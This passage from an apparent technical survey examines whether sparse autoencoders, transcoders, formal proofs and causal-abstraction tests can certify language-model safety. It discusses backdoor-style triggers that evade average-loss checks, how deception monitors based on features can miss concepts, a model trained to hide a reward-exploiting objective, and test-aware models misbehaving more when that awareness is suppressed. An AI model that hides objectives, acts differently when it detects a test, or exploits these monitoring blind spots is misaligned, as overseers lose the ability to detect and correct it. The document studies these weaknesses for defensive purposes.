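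Sampling arguments need a loss with a limited range, but −log₂ p has no upper limit. Every prediction is therefore mixed half and half with uniform guessing, which keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits, a range 16.97 bits wide. Llama's average loss after mixing is 5.29 bits on 32-token snippets of English web text.

Let R(M) be the model's average loss over all such text and R(S) the patched model's. On any snippet, the model's loss is at most the patched model's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over snippets gives

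R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε,

where ε, the *reconstruction gap*, is the average absolute difference. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) had already defined the gap in this way.

The next step concerns features that are missing from the calibration data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the autoencoder on 2.24 million tokens, keep the 64 strongest features at each token, and collect every feature that appears at least once. They then allow the patched model to use only this pool, and call its average loss R(G). If a new input needs no feature from outside the pool, the restriction changes nothing. Otherwise it can change the loss by at most 16.97 bits. If u is the probability that an input needs an uncovered feature, then R(S) ≤ R(G) + 16.97u, and therefore

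R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + 16.97u.

At layer 30, the measured values give 6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits. All three quantities are sample averages, so each needs a margin for an unlucky sample. With 10,000 snippets and δ = 0.05, the margins add 0.75 bits, which makes the certified bound 7.92 bits.

The first inequality is a valid bound even without the pool. The pool shows whether the calibration data covered the features that new text activates. It also allows a stricter version of the bound, which must hold for every possible pool of the same size. At layer 30, this version gives 13.74 bits.

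### How good a stand-in has to be to pass

The bound includes the reconstruction gap ε twice, because the patched model's loss already exceeds the original's by almost exactly ε and the formula then adds ε again. The bound is therefore roughly 5.29 + 2ε, which is below the loss from uniform guessing as long as ε is less than about 5.8 bits. A stand-in could meet that threshold while giving the correct next token, on geometric average, a probability more than 50 times lower than the original model does.

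Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the measurement at eight layers. The bound in the table leaves out the sampling margins. The last column shows how often the patched model's most likely next token matches the original's.

| Layer | Patched model's loss | Reconstruction gap | Uncovered inputs | Bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0% |
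| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67% |

At layer 16 the bound is just above 16.97 bits, the level of uniform guessing, so no number of test snippets can make it informative. Without the term for uncovered features, the bound would be 16.17 bits and would pass. More calibration data might lower the bound enough to pass, since at layer 30 an eightfold increase cut the uncovered share from 25% to 0.3%. But this would not improve the patched model, which would still disagree with the original about the most likely token more than 80% of the time. A bound below uniform guessing is therefore weak evidence that the two models behave alike.

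Scores on standard tests follow the same pattern. On HellaSwag, where a model must pick the right ending for a short text from four options, Llama scores 63%. The patched model scores 58% at layer 30 and 27% at layer 4, barely better than chance.

### How the error grows through the layers

An error at layer 4 passes through many more layers than one at layer 30, so the early layers might do worse only because their errors have longer to grow. To test this, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and patched runs at the patched layer and after each later layer. They measured the difference with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two predicted distributions are identical.

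At layers 4 and 8, the two runs differ from the start, and the difference grows sharply within one or two layers, reaching more than 11 bits by the end. At layers 12 to 20, the difference starts smaller but still builds up. From layer 24 on, it starts small and hardly grows. The reconstruction is therefore better at the later layers, and the difference is amplified less per layer.

The pattern doesn't hold in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, where the bound is nearly the same at every layer tested. At layer 6, patching raises the average loss only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits, and the certified bound with 10,000 snippets is 8.28 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing.

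Part of the contrast may come from the test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token for every model, but the Llama autoencoders were trained to use 192. The GPT-2 autoencoder was trained with the penalty method and has no fixed number. At layer 30, the number of snippets needed before the stricter bound beat uniform guessing fell from about 774,000 with 16 features to 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. They didn't report a result for 192. The poor results at Llama's early layers may therefore reflect the 64-feature limit as much as the autoencoders.

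### What the certificate leaves out

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say plainly that the autoencoder isn't needed to bound Llama's average loss. The same 10,000 snippets give a direct bound of about 5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the autoencoder. Their purpose is to find out whether the autoencoder's features keep enough information to support any such bound. The reconstruction gap is the useful number for that, and the certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

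Average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into its code after a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens, and the patched model never does this. Even if the loss on that token changes by the maximum of 16.97 bits, the average changes by only 0.000017 bits, far less than the sampling margin of 0.75 bits. The 10,000 snippets contain 320,000 tokens, so they would probably not include the trigger.

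One of the paper's experiments shows how little the average loss can change when features are removed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration data, which cut about 17,000 more features from the pool at layer 30. About 89% of the test inputs then needed a feature that was no longer available, but the average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. If one of the removed features had been the only sign of a dangerous behaviour, the average loss would not have revealed it. The certified bound rose to 22.9 bits, but only because it assumes that every uncovered input does the maximum damage.

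The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the test text. Two models can assign that token the same probability while assigning different probabilities to all the others. The certificate also covers only text like the test snippets. It still held when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but became vacuous when all the tokens were random. Neither test resembles a long conversation with someone who is trying to make the model misbehave.

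The certificate also does not show that a feature's label is accurate. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reassigned the strengths to the wrong features, the reconstruction gap grew much larger, so it matters which feature is active. But they point out that the same might happen with a dictionary nobody could interpret.

### Replacing the computation as well

Patching one layer shows which information the features keep, but not how the model computes with it. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A *transcoder* is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

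In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer model, a replacement model with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. The average reconstruction error was 11.5%. With 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, the error was 21.7%.

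Because the stand-in is wrong half the time, it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the activations at their values on that prompt. They also add an *error term* to the transcoder's prediction of each MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. If the MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. An *attribution graph* then shows how the active features and the error terms contribute to the answer.

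Error terms make the local replacement model's output exactly the same as the original's, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. If the original value is 10, a transcoder that always predicted 0 would get an error term of 10 and match just as well. The match also holds only for one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the error terms are specific to the input.

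A better measure is how much of the graph runs through error terms. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The *replacement score* is stricter and considers whole paths from the prompt to the answer. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable.

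The unexplained part can be essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits built from autoencoder features. The part of these circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit alone fully reproduces the model's performance. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

Error terms can also dominate in the cases that matter most for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, with the letters scrambled to disguise it. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, which is also often true of attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

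### Same output, different mechanism

The transcoder could reconstruct activations perfectly on ordinary text and still compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by changing some activations in both the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error is already about 0.4. The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct activations better.

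In one example, the original model may use a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merges the chain into features at the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model does use the chain, the graph leaves it out.

The graph also doesn't explain the attention patterns, which are held frozen. When the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it selected that option. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to break down attention.

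Low reconstruction error doesn't even guarantee similar predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tried a much simpler stand-in for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They kept only the most active of the model's own neurons at each token and trained one linear map to correct the result. This reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting predictions were closer to the original model's. The comparison probably favours the neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on the predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs. The result still shows that some of what a transcoder captures has little effect on what the model does.

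They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the transcoders they examined, these features typically made up around half of all activity. These features also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP on how small changes in the input affect the output.

### Proving something from an explanation

Researchers use attribution graphs to find possible explanations, which they then test by experiment. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked for proof. They argued that if people understand how a network works, they should be able to use that understanding to prove that it performs well, with less computation than running it on every input.

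The networks were tiny transformers with one attention layer, no MLP and about 8,000 parameters. Each receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The explanation is that the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the network copies whatever it attends to. The average accuracy of 151 such networks was 99.92%.

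| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the second but lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more.

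The loss comes from parts of the network that the explanation treats as noise. In an experiment, researchers can switch off such a part and see that the accuracy hardly changes. A proof, however, must allow for the worst possible noise values unless it rules them out. Several worst cases may be unable to occur together, but a proof that doesn't account for how they are connected must still add them up. One algebraic trick that accounts for such a connection raises the proven accuracy from 35% to 70%.

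Sometimes the noise makes the proof useless. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each matrix separately, which would have taken less computation. Each simplification had a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the bound became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

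Better explanations give tighter bounds. Among proofs of similar length, networks that fit the simple pattern more closely had higher proven accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the same idea to compare explanations of small networks trained on an algebra task. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

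People had to write these proofs by hand for each type of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to generate them from a *crosscoder*, a dictionary that describes the activations at many layers with a single set of features. If e_l is the error at layer l, K_l is that layer's Lipschitz constant and t_l is the error in predicting how the features change from one layer to the next, then

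e_l ≤ K_l·e_{l−1} + t_l.

This is the same growth rule as for deterministic systems, with layers in place of time steps. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The paper's bound is non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof includes only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total input to a neuron. A penalty during training raises its share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, or to 80% with a 20% increase. The penalty makes the simplification more accurate, but not accurate enough for a proof about the whole model.

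### Circuits with a proven match

A *circuit* is a part of a network that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour by itself. To test one, researchers fix everything outside it at constant values, such as zero, and check whether the output stays about the same. They normally do this on a sample of inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a proof instead of a sample. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a set tolerance for every input in a small region around the given examples. This is the same kind of guarantee that Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe's solver gives for a neural abstraction.

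The algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the match still holds. The next table compares these circuits with those the same algorithm finds using sampled inputs. The components are neurons in the digit task and image filters in the other tasks.

| Task | Components, sampled | Components, proven | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per proven circuit |
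|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All of the proven circuits match the network throughout the region, because the algorithm accepts only circuits that do. Most of the sampled circuits stop matching somewhere very close to the inputs on which they passed, although adding a few components usually fixes this. Sampling takes less than half a second per circuit, and the proofs take thousands of times longer.

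The constants that replace the components outside the circuit are another arbitrary choice. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every value the removed components could have for inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual constants passed this test.

These are small image networks from the verification literature, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the data used to find it. This guarantee protects against an explanation that depends on a few examples, but it doesn't bound the difference between the circuit's output and the model's.

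An explanation can match a network on every input without being the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network whose output equals its second input, x₂. One of its components computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", which together also give x₂. Both circuits reproduce the network exactly and contain nothing unnecessary, but they describe different computations.

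## Whether features mean what their labels say

Suppose a developer uses a sparse autoencoder to monitor a language model and argues that the model did not deceive a user, because no deception feature was active. This argument has four premises.

- The dictionary contains a feature for deception.
- That feature is active whenever the model is deceptive.
- The feature's label is right.
- The model's behaviour depends on the feature, so that it can't deceive anyone while the feature is inactive.

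Low reconstruction error doesn't establish any of these. It shows that the active features add up to roughly the right activation, which can be true even if their labels are wrong. The argument is also unusual in drawing a conclusion from an inactive feature. A wrong label is more serious there because nobody follows up an inactive feature, whereas following up a mislabeled active one only wastes some of an investigator's time.

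### One activation, two sets of features

A representation is *identifiable* if the data allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the features. Take a dictionary with four directions in two dimensions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (0.8, −0.6). The activation (1, 1) then has at least two exact descriptions:

(1, 1) = 1·a + 1·b = 1.4·c + 0.2·d.

Two autoencoders with this dictionary could each reconstruct the activation perfectly from two active features and have no active feature in common. If *a* is the deception feature, it is active in one autoencoder and inactive in the other.

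In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that meets a given error bound and activates every feature at least sometimes has an alternative. This second continuous encoder meets the same bound with the same dictionary but activates different features on a non-negligible share of inputs. So even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the runs could still differ in which features they activate.

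The theorem doesn't apply to every dictionary. A classical condition that rules out the problem is *restricted isometry*. If z is the list of feature strengths and Dz is the activation they add up to, the condition is

(1 − ρ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + ρ)|z|²

for some small ρ and every z with few non-zero entries. If two sparse lists give the same activation, D turns their difference into zero, so by the left-hand inequality the difference must itself be zero. In the example, the difference is (1, 1, −1.4, −0.2), which has a squared length of 4, and D turns it into zero. The condition therefore fails.

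Nobody can check every combination of features in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from pairs of real inputs. They prove that two runs must then nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active features if the error is small on almost every input and the features occur in varied enough combinations.

They also measured agreement between runs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 4,096 features with 40 active per token. In the table, overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

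| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Also allows negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises violations of the condition | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also has a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two standard runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active features. The version with the lowest reconstruction error has the least agreement. That version reached an overlap of 0.997 on artificial data made from a known sparse dictionary, so the method can work. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck in poor solutions. Another possible explanation is that real activations aren't sums of 40 fixed directions.

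### A new dictionary from every seed

A number called the *seed* determines the random values a training run starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner.

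For a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of features were shared on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 58% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Short training may explain part of the low figure. They trained on 100 to 150 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for their Pythia autoencoders and found that longer training increases the overlap. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty method also give more consistent dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlap less, which is a problem for developers who need a large one to catch rare concepts.

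Some of the unshared features are meaningful. In one run, a feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest available partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. If a feature for deception can go missing in the same way, a developer may fail to find one only because of the random seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

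### Concepts that are present while their features are inactive

A feature can be inactive even when its concept is present. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart. If the concepts' true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best autoencoder gives them strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second concept's feature is inactive although the concept is clearly present. The model's activation still differs from what the first concept alone would produce, so later layers could react to the second.

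This can happen even when reconstruction is perfect. In another of their examples, two concepts point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, leaving 0.2 in the first direction, so the autoencoder reconstructs the activation exactly with the second feature at zero. This case is less worrying for a safety argument, because the later layers can't recover the second concept from that activation either. Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is guaranteed for their simplified autoencoder when concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together, but not in general.

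Training for sparsity also causes *feature absorption*. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" by the direction (1, 0) and "lion" by (0, 1), so the activation for the word "lion" is (1, 1). Reproducing this activation with those two directions takes two active features. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) can also reproduce it, and training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features. The "starts with L" feature is then active on most words that start with L, but not on "lion".

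*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption with first letters, because anyone can check whether a word starts with L. The method first finds the few features that best identify such words, then looks for words on which these features are inactive because a more specific feature has taken over. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer active at a time. By analogy, a general deception feature might be inactive on a phishing email because a "phishing email" feature has absorbed it. A monitor that watches only the deception feature would then miss the deception, though an investigator who looked at all the active features might notice it.

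### Simpler detectors and random dictionaries

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train directly on a model's activations, using labelled examples of one concept. If a probe detects a concept that the features miss, the activations contained the information, but the autoencoder lost it or spread it across many features.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested the detectors on data unlike their training data. The features did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

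In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that sparse autoencoder features at first seemed helpful for finding poor-quality data sets and spurious correlations, but that simpler methods gave similar results. They write in a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

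*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with partly random ones. On artificial data, the trained autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, leaving either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values made classifiers that use five features only 3 to 8% worse. When the decoder's directions could move only slightly from their random start, reconstruction was about as good as with full training. An autoencoder can therefore do well on classification and reconstruction, two common tests, without having learned the model's own concepts.

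Features can still be useful. A dictionary might find a concept that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it needs labelled examples. But a monitor for deception has a known target, so a probe seems the better starting point if researchers can collect good examples.

### Labels that language models write and score

A dictionary with 131,000 features is too big for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads passages on which a feature was active and writes a short description as the label. A second language model gets the label and a mixture of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The share it gets right is the label's *detection score*.

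Paulo and Belrose scored the feature labels of two autoencoders, testing each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it was not. Guessing would score about 0.5. The labels averaged 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Many labels describe their features only loosely.

Even an excellent score doesn't show that a feature detects most instances of its concept. Suppose 1% of all passages are deceptive, and a feature labelled "deception" is active on half of the deceptive ones and no others. About 0.5% of the inactive passages are then deceptive. A scorer that recognized deception perfectly would predict activity correctly on all the active passages and 99.5% of the inactive ones, so the label would score 0.997 even though the feature misses half of the deceptive passages.

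To find out how often a deception feature misses deception, researchers have to collect deceptive passages and count how many activate it. The right passages are hard to get. Text about deception is plentiful, but a feature that is active on crime novels may be inactive when the model itself misleads a user.

People can check a sample of the automated judgements. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. They asked GPT-4o and human annotators to rate how relevant 500 features were to safety, from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points.

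This is good evidence that GPT-4o reads the passages much as people do. But both saw the same passages, all of which activated the feature, so their agreement doesn't show what the feature misses. The labels also add to the regress, because a claim about one network now relies on a second network that learned its features, a third that named them and a fourth that graded the names, with people checking a sample at the end.

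### Testing what the model uses

A feature that matches its label perfectly may still play no part in the model's behaviour. For example, a model can represent that a sentence is in French and never use this information. Researchers find out what a model uses by changing its activations and observing the output.

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a computation with the corresponding part from another input. For example, the usual algorithm for adding 27 + 64 = 91 carries a 1 from the ones column, since 7 + 4 = 11. For 18 + 11 = 29, it carries nothing. If we run the algorithm on the first sum but replace its carry with the one from the second, it outputs 81. To test whether a language model uses the same algorithm, researchers run it on both sums, replace the part of the first run's activation that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from the second run, and then run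 the remaining layers. If the model uses that algorithm and the researchers have found the right part, the output should change to 81.

*Causal abstraction* makes this a general definition. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then A is an abstraction of N if

τ(result of N under i) = result of A under ω(i)

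for every intervention i that ω can translate. This is a transfer condition, and it is stricter than equal outputs, because the two must also agree after someone interferes with them. In practice, researchers test a sample of interchange interventions and report the share on which the outputs agree.

A network rarely stores a quantity such as the carry in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore train a reversible map, usually a rotation, that turns the activation into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and map the result back, so the test of the abstraction contains another learned component.

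### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.

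An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can arrange the new coordinates so that every swap leads to an activation with the desired output. The match is then perfect, but the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

The experiments went further than the theorem by also matching the algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. With a neural network as the map, the match was 100% even for untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

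However, the flexible maps matched poorly when the names in the test differed from those in training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this kind of generalisation should be central to such tests, but say they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the definition. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, so in a minimal sense the network does implement the algorithm. But they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task.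 But they don't insist on linear maps, and they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

Their answer seems right for a safety argument, which is always about new inputs. It also means a high match on familiar inputs isn't enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable, and monitoring a single feature requires knowing that.

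### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to avoid the problem. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the later layers don't use it. The second, n, makes the next verb plural if it is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1.

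Now define new coordinates u = g and v = n − g, a linear map that we can reverse with g = u and n = v + u. For "The man next to the counter", u = −1 and v = 0. If we keep v fixed and replace u with 1, its value from a sentence about a woman, then n becomes 0 + 1 = 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model never uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are" here, but the experiment makes it look as if it does because n depends on u under this map.

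They call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. They found the gender example in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

They also found a more plausible parasite in Llama 3.1 8B, for the carry in two-digit addition. Changing this feature raised or lowered the model's answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. But removing the two dimensions that the map had used reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They note that the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly relies on the feature, because models sometimes compensate for missing parts.

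They suspect that sparse autoencoders could make the same mistake by merging two such directions into one feature. The deception argument also requires that the model can't lie without the feature. Researchers often strengthen a feature and observe that the model starts to lie, but this shows only that the feature can cause lying. To test whether the model needs the feature to lie, researchers have to remove it in situations where the model normally lies and check whether the model stops lying. Even then, the model may have another way to lie in situations they didn't try.

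### Audits with a planted objective

Features have a better record as leads for an investigation. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic described an experiment in which one group trained a language model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The model had learned about the flaws of reward models from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Its objective was to exploit such flaws for a higher score, and further training taught it not to admit this.

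Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included features from a sparse autoencoder, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

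An audit like this doesn't need the four premises. If a feature has the wrong label, the team follows it up and finds nothing. If a feature is missing, the team may still find the objective in another way.

Shi and colleagues used features similarly, to find influential training data. They chose 32 safety-related features and used them to rank pairs of answers by how strongly each pair taught the reward model to prefer safe behaviour. Reversing the preferences in a few of the top-ranked pairs made the reward model much worse on a safety test but hardly affected its scores for ordinary chat. This confirmed that the features had picked out something relevant, whether or not their labels were exactly right.

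Developers have also used features in published safety assessments, including the one for Claude Opus 4.6. For its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for features whose activity on prompts that test for misaligned behaviour had increased during training. Some of them seemed to represent suspicion that a situation was fake or a test. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This gave them a specific reason to doubt part of the model's good results, one they couldn't have got from the results alone.

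### From a known answer to an unknown one

A test with a planted objective shows that a method can work, and repeating the test on enough models also measures the method's success rate. The 2025 experiment had four teams but only one model, so it gives little evidence of how success varies between models. If auditors found the planted objective in 20 out of 20 independently made models, they could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 14% of objectives planted in the same way.

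That rate applies to a model with unknown objectives only if a real hidden objective would be about as easy to find as a planted one. This is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to whole models. It may not hold, because the planted objective came from documents that described it in plain words. The training data therefore contained direct evidence of the objective, and the model probably had clear representations of it. An objective that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might have neither.

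Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%. If the audit finds only 20% of real hidden objectives, the chance falls only to about 8.2%. Tests on planted objectives can supply the 75% figure, but measuring the rate for real hidden objectives would require a collection of them that somebody had already found by other means.

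## Checking the checker, and where the regress stops

Solvers, model checkers and network verifiers produced many of the bounds in the earlier sections. These are complicated programs, and a bug in one can lead to a false safety claim even when the mathematics is right.

### Verifiers that wrongly report "safe"

A *neural-network verifier* tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region, or to find a counterexample. One way to catch bugs in verifiers is to run several on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between thirteen verifiers, in which a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Eight tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.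 These counts also include cases where a tool claimed that a property fails but gave no valid counterexample, which is a less dangerous mistake than a false "safe".

Most of the correct answers are unknown in advance, so the organisers reject a "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They therefore don't penalise a mistake that all the tools share.

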